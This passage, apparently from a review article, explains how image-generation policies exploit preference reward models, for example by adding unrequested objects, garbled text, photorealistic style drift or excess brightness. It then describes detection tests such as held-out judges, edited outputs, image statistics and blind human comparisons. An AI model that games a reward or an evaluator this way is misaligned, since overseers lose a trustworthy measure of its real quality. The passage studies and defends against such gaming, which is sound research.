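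The preference reward was therefore still unsafe to optimize alone, even with a reward model trained on five million votes. More votes did help when it was combined with the checklist and the constraint score described below. The win rate for that mix rose from 53.7 percent with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes to 60.7 percent with 100,000 and 64.2 percent with the full set.

### Gates and vetoes

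A policy can also exploit a checklist of requested objects by adding extra objects that make the requested ones easier to recognize. One prompt was for toys visible only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a policy trained on preference and the checklist added a solid toy horse on the table.

Ban and colleagues therefore add a constraint score, the share of yes answers to questions about unwanted content, such as whether the background is plain as requested. Some prompts, such as "Cat in red moccasins", leave room for extra detail like a setting, so Gemini sorts the prompts into strict, neutral and open, and the constraint score counts only for strict ones. Two of the researchers labeled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with Gemini on whether a prompt was strict 89.5 percent of the time.

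They then examined 205 failures of a policy trained this way and found two recurring exploits. The policy added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it turned drawings into photorealistic scenes. A detector for each exploit now checks every image it applies to. The style detector compares the image with one from the original generator, because style drift is hard to detect from a single image.

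Let z_pref, z_check and z_con be the preference, checklist and constraint scores, each normalized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the batch. The combined reward is

R = z_pref − v · max(z_pref, 0) + z_check + g · z_con,

where g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example for a strict prompt that asks for a storybook drawing of a fox:

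| Image | Preference | Checklist | Constraint | Exploit | R without veto | R with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple drawing of a fox | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Striking photo of a fox | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Photo style | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Dull drawing with garbled text | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Garbled text | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the veto, training would favor the photo. The veto removes the photo's preference reward of 1.6, so training favors the simple drawing instead. The dull drawing's reward doesn't change because its preference score was already negative.

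The simple drawing gets no bonus for avoiding the exploits. Ban and colleagues chose this rule because the policy could exploit a bonus by producing images that merely satisfy the detectors, whatever else is wrong with them.

A bonus also causes problems when it is normalized. If 10 percent of images contain an exploit, a normalized detector score gives clean images 0.33 and exploit images −3. If 1 percent do, the scores are 0.10 and −9.9. The rarer the exploit, the more a single detection or false alarm outweighs every other reward.

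The veto can miss an exploit because it acts on scores normalized over the whole batch of 48 prompts. Suppose all 24 images for one prompt have preference scores between −2 and −1, and the one at −1 scores highest because of an exploit. The veto removes only positive scores, so this image still ranks first. Whether the veto works can therefore depend on the arbitrary constant C(x), which is unrelated to the images. Normalizing within each prompt's group before applying the veto would avoid this.

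The rewards are also not fully independent, even though they serve different purposes. The Arena reward model builds on Qwen3.6-27B, and the same Qwen model answers the checklist and constraint questions and runs the detectors. All of them could miss a visual defect that Qwen represents poorly. Using PickScore as the preference reward adds a different encoder.

### What each part contributed

The table shows how often trained versions of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, according to Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. The 95 percent intervals extend about 2 to 3 points either way.

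| Training reward | Arena reward model: Gemini | Arena reward model: GPT-5.4 | PickScore: Gemini | PickScore: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Adding the gated constraint score | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| Adding the vetoes as well | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Averaging the policies with and without vetoes | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

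The checklist reward alone did badly, winning 36.6 percent with Gemini and 36.7 percent with GPT-5.4. Neither kind of reward clearly improved the generator by itself, so the gain from combining them is good evidence that each limits the damage the other does.

Mixing different kinds of reward isn't always enough, though. Ban and colleagues also tried the recipe released with DiffusionNFT, the training algorithm they use. It combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore throughout, and adds object detection in one stage and text recognition in another. The resulting model won only 29.0 percent of comparisons judged by Gemini. The three scorers used throughout all have CLIP-type encoders, and none checks a prompt's requirements one by one.

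Removing the gate, so that the constraint score applied to every prompt, lowered the win rate from 64.2 to 60.5 percent with the Arena reward model and from 58.1 to 52.0 percent with PickScore. In one sample image, the version without the gate replaced a harmless background with flat white.

The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, but they worked better than a bonus for passing the detectors. With the Arena reward model, the win rate was 63.5 percent with vetoes and 52.6 percent with the bonus. With PickScore, it was 57.1 percent with vetoes and 41.9 percent with the bonus. More of the veto-trained policy's wins came from its clean text, but the paper doesn't count how often garbled text or photographic drift appeared before and after, so the evidence that the vetoes reduced these exploits is indirect.

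The last row of the table comes from averaging the weights of two policies, as Ramé and colleagues did with reward models. Both policies are LoRA adapters on the same generator, and the final adapter applies half of each one's change. Of the 1,000 prompts, the policy without vetoes clearly lost to the original generator on 204, and the policy with vetoes clearly lost on 234. Both clearly lost on 92. If their losses were unrelated, they would have shared about 48, so the two policies have some weaknesses in common but also differ considerably. Averaging two checkpoints of a single run gave lower win rates, 64.4 percent with the Arena reward model and 56.1 percent with PickScore.

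Most of these figures are somewhat too favorable because the researchers used Gemini's verdicts on the same 1,000 prompts to choose the best of five checkpoints. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the averaged policy still won 60.1 percent, but the gated constraint score's lead over preference and checklist alone shrank from about five points to less than one (56.3 against 55.6 percent). Each result also comes from a single training run.

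### The public vote

Ban and colleagues then entered their models on Arena's leaderboard, where users compared the images without knowing which generator had made them.

| Generator | Original rating | Rating after training | Difference | Implied win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | 69 | 60% |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | 20 | 53% |

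LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboard, computes 95 percent intervals in its standard example. If the ± figures are such intervals and the ratings are independent, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 ± 19 points and Ideogram-4 gained 20 ± 14. FLUX.2-dev's improvement is clear, while Ideogram-4's is small but probably real. The smaller gain made Ideogram-4 the highest-rated open model on the leaderboard as of September 4, 2026.

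The votes also help calibrate the learned judges. For the averaged FLUX.2-dev policy with the Arena reward model, the votes implied 60 percent, while Gemini gave 66.0 percent and GPT-5.4 gave 57.2 percent. For Ideogram-4, both judges gave higher percentages than the public votes did, at 55.3 and 62.3 percent.

The vote provides little evidence about the vetoes' effect. The FLUX.2-dev policy trained without them scored 1190.3, 12 points below the averaged policy and within the margin of error. The researchers used no vetoes for Ideogram-4 because they saw no clear exploits in its images, but they did use the lettering reward, which they had added after finding that training could badly damage the model's ability to render text.

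This paper gives ratings for three trained models. All its researchers are affiliated with Arena, which runs the vote. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes a policy of showing unreleased models under anonymous labels until they have at least 1,000 votes. Arena also lets developers test several variants, so a published score can be the one that benefited most from chance.

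### What voters can and can't correct

A public vote can expose errors that the reward model makes and people don't. For example, voters could have noticed if training had filled the images with garbled text because the reward model overrated it. A vote is less useful for detecting a bias that the reward model learned from voters. The training prompts also came from Arena, and the entries presumably used the Arena reward model, which had the higher win rates with Gemini. The ratings therefore show that the generators improved for Arena's users, whose tastes had helped define the reward.

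Voters' preferences only partly reflect faithfulness to the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* compares the leaderboard positions of 11 commercial generators with their checklist scores. Recraft V4 was 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the 11 on the checklist, while HunyuanImage 3.0 was 15th on the leaderboard but tenth on the checklist. The researchers call the leaderboard a weak proxy for faithfulness, though the rank correlation works out to about 0.65. The benchmark's unusually long prompts may also explain some of the difference.

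Attractive faces can change ratings by more than either of Arena's training runs did. Mannering and colleagues used the choices of 47 participants to simulate Elo ratings for real photographs of less attractive people and generated images of more attractive people. The generated faces led by about 124 points. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they led by about 12 points. The first comparison had a much larger gap in attractiveness, and a leaderboard covers many subjects besides faces, so the effect on a real ranking would be smaller.

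The same preference can override a prompt. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher-scoring images matched the prompt less well, but voters who like attractive faces might not object.

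According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena removes votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns, duplicate votes and low-quality image prompts. It also found that some voters favored the model on the left, and corrected for this in several of its text and document rankings. These measures address careless or mechanical voting, but they don't remove a sincere preference for beauty, because people with that preference vote consistently.

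A developer can try to remove such a preference from the reward instead. Mannering and colleagues fitted a simple correction that subtracts the part of a score that depends on predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator on the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues showed that such training is necessary to find out whether it then exploits another bias.

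Ban and colleagues didn't test the Arena reward model for this preference. They also report no public rating for FLUX.2-dev trained on the preference reward alone, so the leaderboard results can't show that the checklist was needed. In Gemini's evaluations, this policy kept its visual appeal but became less faithful to its prompts. A high public rating for it would mean that Arena's voters accept less faithful images if they look good.

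## Tests that tell real improvement from exploited bias

A public vote like Arena's comes only after a developer has trained a model and shown it to many users. Tests that take less effort can give an earlier warning. No calculation on the training scores alone can reveal a bias that all the reward models share, so each test needs something from outside the reward: another scorer, a more restricted policy, measurements of the outputs, edited copies of them, or people's choices.

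### Held-out scorers followed through training

The most common check is to score outputs at regular intervals during training with a model that isn't used in the training. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *DiT-Reward* while testing a reward model of the same name, built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The generator processes a finished image with a tiny amount of added noise, and a small network turns features from four of the generator's 38 layers into a score. They trained DiT-Reward on the same collection of human choices as HPSv3. On HPSv3's test set, DiT-Reward predicted 77.6 percent of people's choices correctly, compared with 76.9 percent for HPSv3.

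Yang and colleagues then trained the original generator with GRPO, once with DiT-Reward as the reward model and once with HPSv3. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Generator | GPT-5, overall | Gemini 3 Flash, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained on HPSv3, average of 18 checkpoints | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained on DiT-Reward, average of 18 checkpoints | 7.41 | 7.02 |

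During the second run, the DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 6-point lead means people would choose the trained generator's image 99.8 percent of the time. The judges' ratings averaged only 0.12 and 0.49 points above the original's, and they peaked while the reward was still climbing. By about step 1,020, both runs showed visible damage, including stiff, front-facing people and invented details.

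The averages in the table hide this pattern because they mix checkpoints from before and after the peak, so the curve over time is more informative than any single comparison. The averages also leave it unclear whether HPSv3 helped at all, since GPT-5 rated the HPSv3-trained policy below the original generator and Gemini rated it slightly above.

To see what a held-out score can prove, split its change during training into three parts:

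Δh = Δq + Δs + Δu.

A held-out score reflects output quality, the error that the held-out scorer shares with the training reward, and the rest of the scorer's error. Training tends to raise both quality and the shared error, because both raise the reward. A rising held-out score can therefore mean better outputs or a growing shared error. A falling score is stronger evidence that outputs have become worse, because the shared error would normally have pushed the score up. It can still be misleading if the held-out scorer penalizes a change that people would welcome.

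The more closely the two scorers are related, the larger s is likely to be. HPSv3's training data includes choices from the datasets behind HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. A developer who trains on HPSv3 or DiT-Reward and then checks the policy with one of those three is partly checking it against the same people's choices. The T5-XXL evaluator had this weakness in Google's experiments.

A shared backbone causes a similar problem. DiT-Reward and the generator it trained both started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so both may represent the same defect poorly. The generator would then tend to draw the defect and the reward model would tend to miss it. A second scorer built on the same features would probably miss it too.

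Checking outputs with a reward model that has a different backbone helps even when both models were trained on the same data, but only partly. Training on HPSv3 led to excessive saturation and contrast, while training on DiT-Reward led to muted colors, out-of-place faces and a weaker match to the prompt. HPSv3 might therefore have caught some of DiT-Reward's errors. Both runs produced stiff, front-facing people, so neither reward model would be a good check for that flaw.

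A judge's ratings are too favorable to a checkpoint it helped choose, as happened in Arena's experiments. The final comparison therefore needs new prompts and preferably another judge.

### A policy that can only change the sampling settings

When a policy has millions of trainable parameters, it is hard to tell whether the reward model was wrong from the start or only failed once training had produced strange images. Lim and Gandelsman's experiment in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) helps distinguish these cases. They left the image generator unchanged and trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to choose the generator's sampling settings for each prompt.

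Each policy controlled one of four settings, and could vary it from one generation step to the next:

- the prompt, which the policy could reword;
- the negative prompt, which describes what to avoid;
- the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image;
- the noise schedule, which sets how quickly the generator removes noise.

The reward was either the HPSv3 score or an image's win rate in pairwise comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often images made with the learned settings beat those made with the default settings, counting a tie as half a win. The margins of error are about five or six points.

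| Generator and setting | Trained on HPSv3: wins on HPSv3 | Trained on HPSv3: wins with Gemini | Trained on Gemini: wins on HPSv3 | Trained on Gemini: wins with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, prompt | 65.4% | 37.7% | 52.1% | 60.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, negative prompt | 73.8% | 57.3% | 58.8% | 56.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, guidance | 63.3% | 42.3% | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, noise schedule | 47.9% | 52.7% | 48.3% | 51.5% |
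| FLUX, prompt | 67.5% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| FLUX, negative prompt | 42.5% | 65.8% | 35.0% | 62.3% |
| FLUX, guidance | 65.0% | 47.4% | 58.8% | 48.9% |
| FLUX, noise schedule | 65.8% | 57.9% | 51.3% | 51.0% |

Training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 win rate above 50 percent in six of the eight cases. In four of those six, the Gemini win rate fell below 50 percent, although for FLUX's guidance scale the drop was within the margin of error. The worst case was the rewording of FLUX's prompts, where the new image's win rate was 67.5 percent under HPSv3 but only 12.5 percent under Gemini.

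In an example from Lim and Gandelsman, a prompt asked for a White House hallway in the style of a vintage black-and-white film. HPSv3 gave a color image 10.953 and a black-and-white image 9.276, though the color image plainly doesn't match the prompt. If we treat these as Bradley-Terry scores, HPSv3 predicted that people would choose the color image 84 percent of the time. The policies trained on HPSv3 likewise learned to drop small but important details from prompts.

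The guidance result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is less dramatic but more useful as a test, because the policy could only adjust one number at each step and couldn't rewrite the request or change the generator. HPSv3 still scored the resulting images higher than the default ones, while Gemini still preferred the default. If Gemini was right, HPSv3 favored worse images among those the original generator could already produce, even without long training that pushed it toward unfamiliar outputs.

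A policy that rewords prompts is much less restricted, since it can word a prompt in countless ways. But a developer can read the new prompts and see what they leave out.

This test depends on the second judge. Lim and Gandelsman report no human comparison for the policies trained on HPSv3, so the low win rates come from Gemini alone. They do report one for the prompt policy trained on Gemini. On ordinary user requests, people chose its Stable Diffusion images over the default ones 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.1 percent for Gemini. On prompts with unusual combinations, such as a dragon blowing water, the figures were 59.5 percent for people and 66.5 percent for Gemini. Gemini's win rates seem to overstate the gain, as one would expect when the judge also supplied the reward, but people also preferred the policy's images on both kinds of prompt.

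A reward model that passes may still be unsafe, because full fine-tuning can produce images that no choice of settings would, and the reward model may badly overrate some of them.

Each run of the experiment took about 12 hours on 37 data-center GPUs, which is a lot of computing for an early check. A developer could learn much of the same before training by generating images at five guidance scales and finding which scale the reward model scores highest. The reward model fails this check if an independent judge prefers the images made at the default scale to those made at the top-scoring one.

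### Brightness, saturation and other simple statistics

Some exploits leave traces that a short program can measure. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tracked brightness, saturation, contrast, colorfulness and whiteness while training four image generators on a preference reward. The generators had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so the researchers could compare each statistic with its average in those photographs.

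The generators were trained on ImageReward at three strengths, with HPSv2 as the held-out scorer. At the lowest strength, the images kept structural faults, such as a dog with a malformed face and a bus with a distorted body. Stronger training repaired some of these faults but also made the images noticeably brighter and whiter. Training on the reward both improved and distorted the images, and the average reward couldn't show how much of its rise came from each effect.

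Their remedy is to repair the faults first, with a reward that uses no preference data. They train a discriminator to tell real photographs from generated images, using features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. If q(x) is the probability of an image among the photographs and p(x) its probability under the generator, the ideal reward is

r(x) = log(q(x)/p(x)).

The discriminator estimates this ratio. The reward is positive for images that the generator produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often.

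After this first stage, HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and a newer aesthetic predictor all gave the images higher scores. None of the four had influenced the training, so the policy could not have learned to exploit them. Beltran-Velez and colleagues then trained the repaired generators on ImageReward. At similar values of brightness or any of the other four statistics, these generators scored higher on HPSv2 than those trained on ImageReward from the start.

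Comparing at equal brightness matters here because HPSv2 tends to favor bright images, as the inpainting experiments showed. Otherwise, a generator could score higher just by producing brighter images.

The generator can exploit the discriminator too. As the weight on the discriminator's reward increased, the generated images first came closer to real ones and then moved away, and at the highest weight the generator collapsed onto a narrow set of high-scoring images. A discriminator trained from scratch, without the DINOv2 features, reached 95 percent validation accuracy but produced the worst generator of the four designs tested. It evidently recognized generated images by signs that had little to do with their flaws.

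A developer can also apply the idea within a single run, by asking how much of the gain remains among images of equal brightness. Here is an invented example with three brightness bands:

| Brightness | Share before training | Average score before | Share after training | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 50% | 4.0 | 10% | 4.2 |
| Medium | 30% | 5.0 | 30% | 5.2 |
| Bright | 20% | 6.0 | 60% | 6.2 |
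| All images | 100% | 4.7 | 100% | 5.7 |

The average score rises by a full point, but within each band it rises by only 0.2. The other 0.8 comes from making more bright images. In general, let w and w′ be a band's share of the images before and after training, and s and t its average score before and after. The gain is then

Σ w(t − s) + Σ (w′ − w)t,

summed over the bands. The first sum is the gain at equal brightness, and the second is the part that brightness carries. The same calculation works for the length of an answer or the share of answers that contain a list.

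The second part is not always bias. If the original images were so dark that people could hardly see the subject, brightening them was a real improvement, and matching on brightness would wrongly subtract that improvement. Similarly, answers can get longer because they now include a step that was missing. Matching shows how much of the gain is associated with a feature, but someone still has to find out whether people want more of that feature.

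Comparing outputs with reference values helps a little. A rise in brightness toward the average of real photographs may be a real improvement, while a rise well past it is a reason to suspect exploited bias. The reference has to suit the task, because the average brightness of ImageNet photographs is a poor standard for a night scene or a watercolor.

Matching also requires some overlap. If every image generated after training is brighter than every image generated before it, none can be matched on brightness. The developer has to choose the statistics in advance and may leave out one that matters. For example, none of the five above would detect that all the people in the pictures now face the camera.

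### Edits that change the surface or the content

Matching relies on whatever outputs the generator produces, and bright images may differ from dim ones in ways other than brightness. Editing an output gives a cleaner comparison because the developer changes one thing and scores the output again.

Evaluator stress tests use two kinds of edit. A surface edit changes the form but keeps the meaning, for example by turning a paragraph into a list. A content edit makes the output worse but leaves its form much the same. For a prompt x and output y, let y_s be the copy with the surface edit and y_c the copy with the damaged content. The two sensitivities are

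S = r(x, y_s) − r(x, y) and C = r(x, y) − r(x, y_c).

Both are differences between scores for the same prompt, so the constant C(x) cancels. Their ratio also doesn't depend on the reward model's scale, so it can be used to compare reward models.

Suppose a reward model gives a summary a score of 2.0. The same summary scores 2.6 when formatted as a list and 1.8 when one key fact is reversed. Then S, the gain from formatting, is 0.6, and C, the loss from the error, is 0.2, so a policy gains three times as much from formatting the summary as a list as from correcting the error. A good reward model would have S close to zero and a large C.

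*EST-PRM* (2026) applies a surface test to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. It varies the structure of the reasoning while holding the correctness of the final answer fixed. Step-by-step scores give training more detailed guidance, but they also give a policy more to exploit. For instance, if the reward is the sum of the step scores, a solution with five steps at 0.9 each earns 4.5, and splitting every step in two could earn 9 without improving the reasoning.

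*EST-PRM* also distinguishes this kind of test from calibration checks, which measure how reliable a model's predictions are on naturally varying data. A reward model can do well on such data and still change its score when only the structure changes, because natural examples seldom vary structure alone.

*RubricRobustness* tests how changes in content affect the scores given by language models that grade answers against expert-written criteria. It takes answers the grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. A sound grader should lower the score each time.

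All three kinds of damage are worth using, because a grader's score can change in the right direction for the wrong reason. A grader that simply favors long answers would lower the score when a part is missing, just as one that measures content would, but it would raise the score when someone adds padding. Reversing a statement barely changes the length, so it is the best of the three for separating content from length.

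These tests show that an evaluator has a weakness, but not that a policy has exploited it. To show that, the developer has to edit the policy's outputs. If training raised the average reward by 1.0, and rewriting the trained policy's lists as paragraphs lowers it by 0.7, most of the gain depended on the format. The developer also has to rewrite the lists in the original policy's outputs, since this may lower their reward too.

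False alarms mostly come from edits that change more than intended. Turning an argument into a list can lose the links between its steps, in which case a lower reward-model score is correct. Brightening a photograph can wash out detail in the sky. People therefore have to check a sample of the edited outputs before anyone relies on the results.

A developer who uses the test as an automatic alarm also needs to know how common exploits are. Suppose the test catches 80 percent of outputs that exploit a bias and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs.

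| Exploited outputs among 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The test is equally accurate in all three rows, but most of its alarms would be false early in training, when exploits are rare. A detection rate measured on a set where half the examples are exploits is a poor guide to how the alarm would perform then. Watching whether the share of flagged outputs rises during training would be safer than acting on each alarm.

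### Blind comparison by people

All the tests so far rely on people at some point, either to check an edit or to decide whether a brighter image is better. Asking people to compare the final outputs is the most direct test and usually the most expensive.

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used it to check a reward model from Alibaba. The reward model rates an image's match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A large model learns to reason about an image before scoring it, and a smaller one learns to give the same scores without writing out the reasoning. When the researchers trained an image generator with the smaller model as the reward, all four scores rose over 10,000 steps.

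Professional annotators then compared images from the generator before and after this training, without knowing which was which, for 400 prompts not used in training. For each prompt, they judged the new image better, about the same or worse. With G, S and B as the three counts, the net preference was

(G − B)/(G + S + B) = 41.3 percent.

The 41.3 percent figure is the new image's win rate minus its loss rate, not the share of comparisons in which people preferred it. Jin and colleagues don't report wins, losses and ties separately, and very different counts can give the same result. With no ties, the new image would have won about 71 percent of the time and lost 29 percent. With 40 percent ties, it would have won about 51 percent and lost 9 percent. Counting each tie as half a win gives 70.7 percent in both cases, which is the figure to compare with the win rates in the sampling experiment.

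If each prompt received one independent verdict, the 95 percent margin of error is at most about nine points, so a net preference of 41.3 percent is too large to be plausibly due to chance. This is good evidence that the generator improved. It doesn't show that the whole rise in reward was real, or that the final checkpoint was better than an earlier one, because the annotators compared the final generator only with its starting point.

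Most improvements are smaller and need more comparisons. Suppose a developer wants to detect a true win rate of 55 percent, using the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of success (the test's power). With n independent comparisons and no real difference, the measured win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. To be significant, it must be 1.96 standard errors above 50 percent. To pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true win rate must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The 5-point difference therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors:

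0.05 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 28 and n = 784.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 70% | 49 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many judgments, and many published studies are too small to detect modest gains. In the sampling experiment, 13 people gave 511 judgments across four comparisons, or about 128 per comparison if they were evenly divided. A comparison of that size would detect a 55 percent win rate only about 20 percent of the time.

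The 784 comparisons must also be independent. If five people judge each pair and their votes have a correlation of 0.4, the developer needs 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 times as many votes by Kish's formula, or about 2,040 votes on 408 pairs. Asking one person about each of 784 pairs takes fewer votes. If people call 40 percent of the pairs equal and the developer drops those ties, getting 784 decisions takes about 1,300 comparisons.

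Even a large blind test can miss problems. A person who sees one pair at a time won't notice that every portrait now has the same pose. People also won't object to a bias they share with the raters who labeled the training data, such as a preference for attractive faces. Asking specific questions, such as whether each image shows everything the prompt asked for, helps with shared bias because raters can then report errors in images they like.

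### One run through the tests

In an invented run, a developer trains an image generator for 1,000 steps on a preference reward and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The average reward rises from 5.0 to 7.0. The table shows how the tests might work together on this run, listing them in order of the resources they require, from least to most.

| Test | Extra work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | A short program, run on existing images | Brightness is well above that of suitable photographs. At equal brightness, the reward gain is 1.2 instead of 2.0. |
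| Edited images | 200 original images, each brightened and separately given one wrong color, plus 200 human choices | Brightening raises the reward by 0.7, and a wrong color lowers it by 0.4. People prefer the unbrightened image in 124 of 200 pairs. |
| Guidance scales | 1,500 images from the original generator (300 prompts at five settings) | The setting with the highest reward wins 41 percent of comparisons with the default, according to an independent judge. |
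| Held-out scorers | 20,000 ratings (two unrelated judges, ten checkpoints, 1,000 prompts) | PickScore, run alongside them, rises throughout. Both judges' ratings peak at step 400 and end below the original generator's. |
| Blind human comparison | 1,600 pairs from new prompts, with one vote each | Step 400 beats the original in 456 of 800 pairs. Step 1,000 beats step 400 in 360 of 800. |

People prefer the original images to the brightened copies, but the reward model scores the brightened copies higher. The 0.8 points associated with brightness are therefore mostly bias, which the statistics alone could not show. Brightness also affects the reward model's score more than a wrong color does, which suggests that the policy may be getting worse at following prompts.

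The guidance test supports the same conclusion and, like the edited-image test, needs no trained policy. The developer could have run both before training and chosen a different reward, or added one that checks images against the prompt. As it is, the held-out judges' scores suggest stopping at step 400. PickScore continues to rise after that, but this is weak evidence of improvement if the reward model was trained partly on the same human choices as PickScore.

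The human comparison confirms the judges' result. People preferred images from the step-400 checkpoint to the original's 57 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the first part of the training did improve the images. They preferred the final checkpoint's images to the step-400 checkpoint's only 45 percent of the time, even though the reward had risen from 6.1 to 7.0 between the two.
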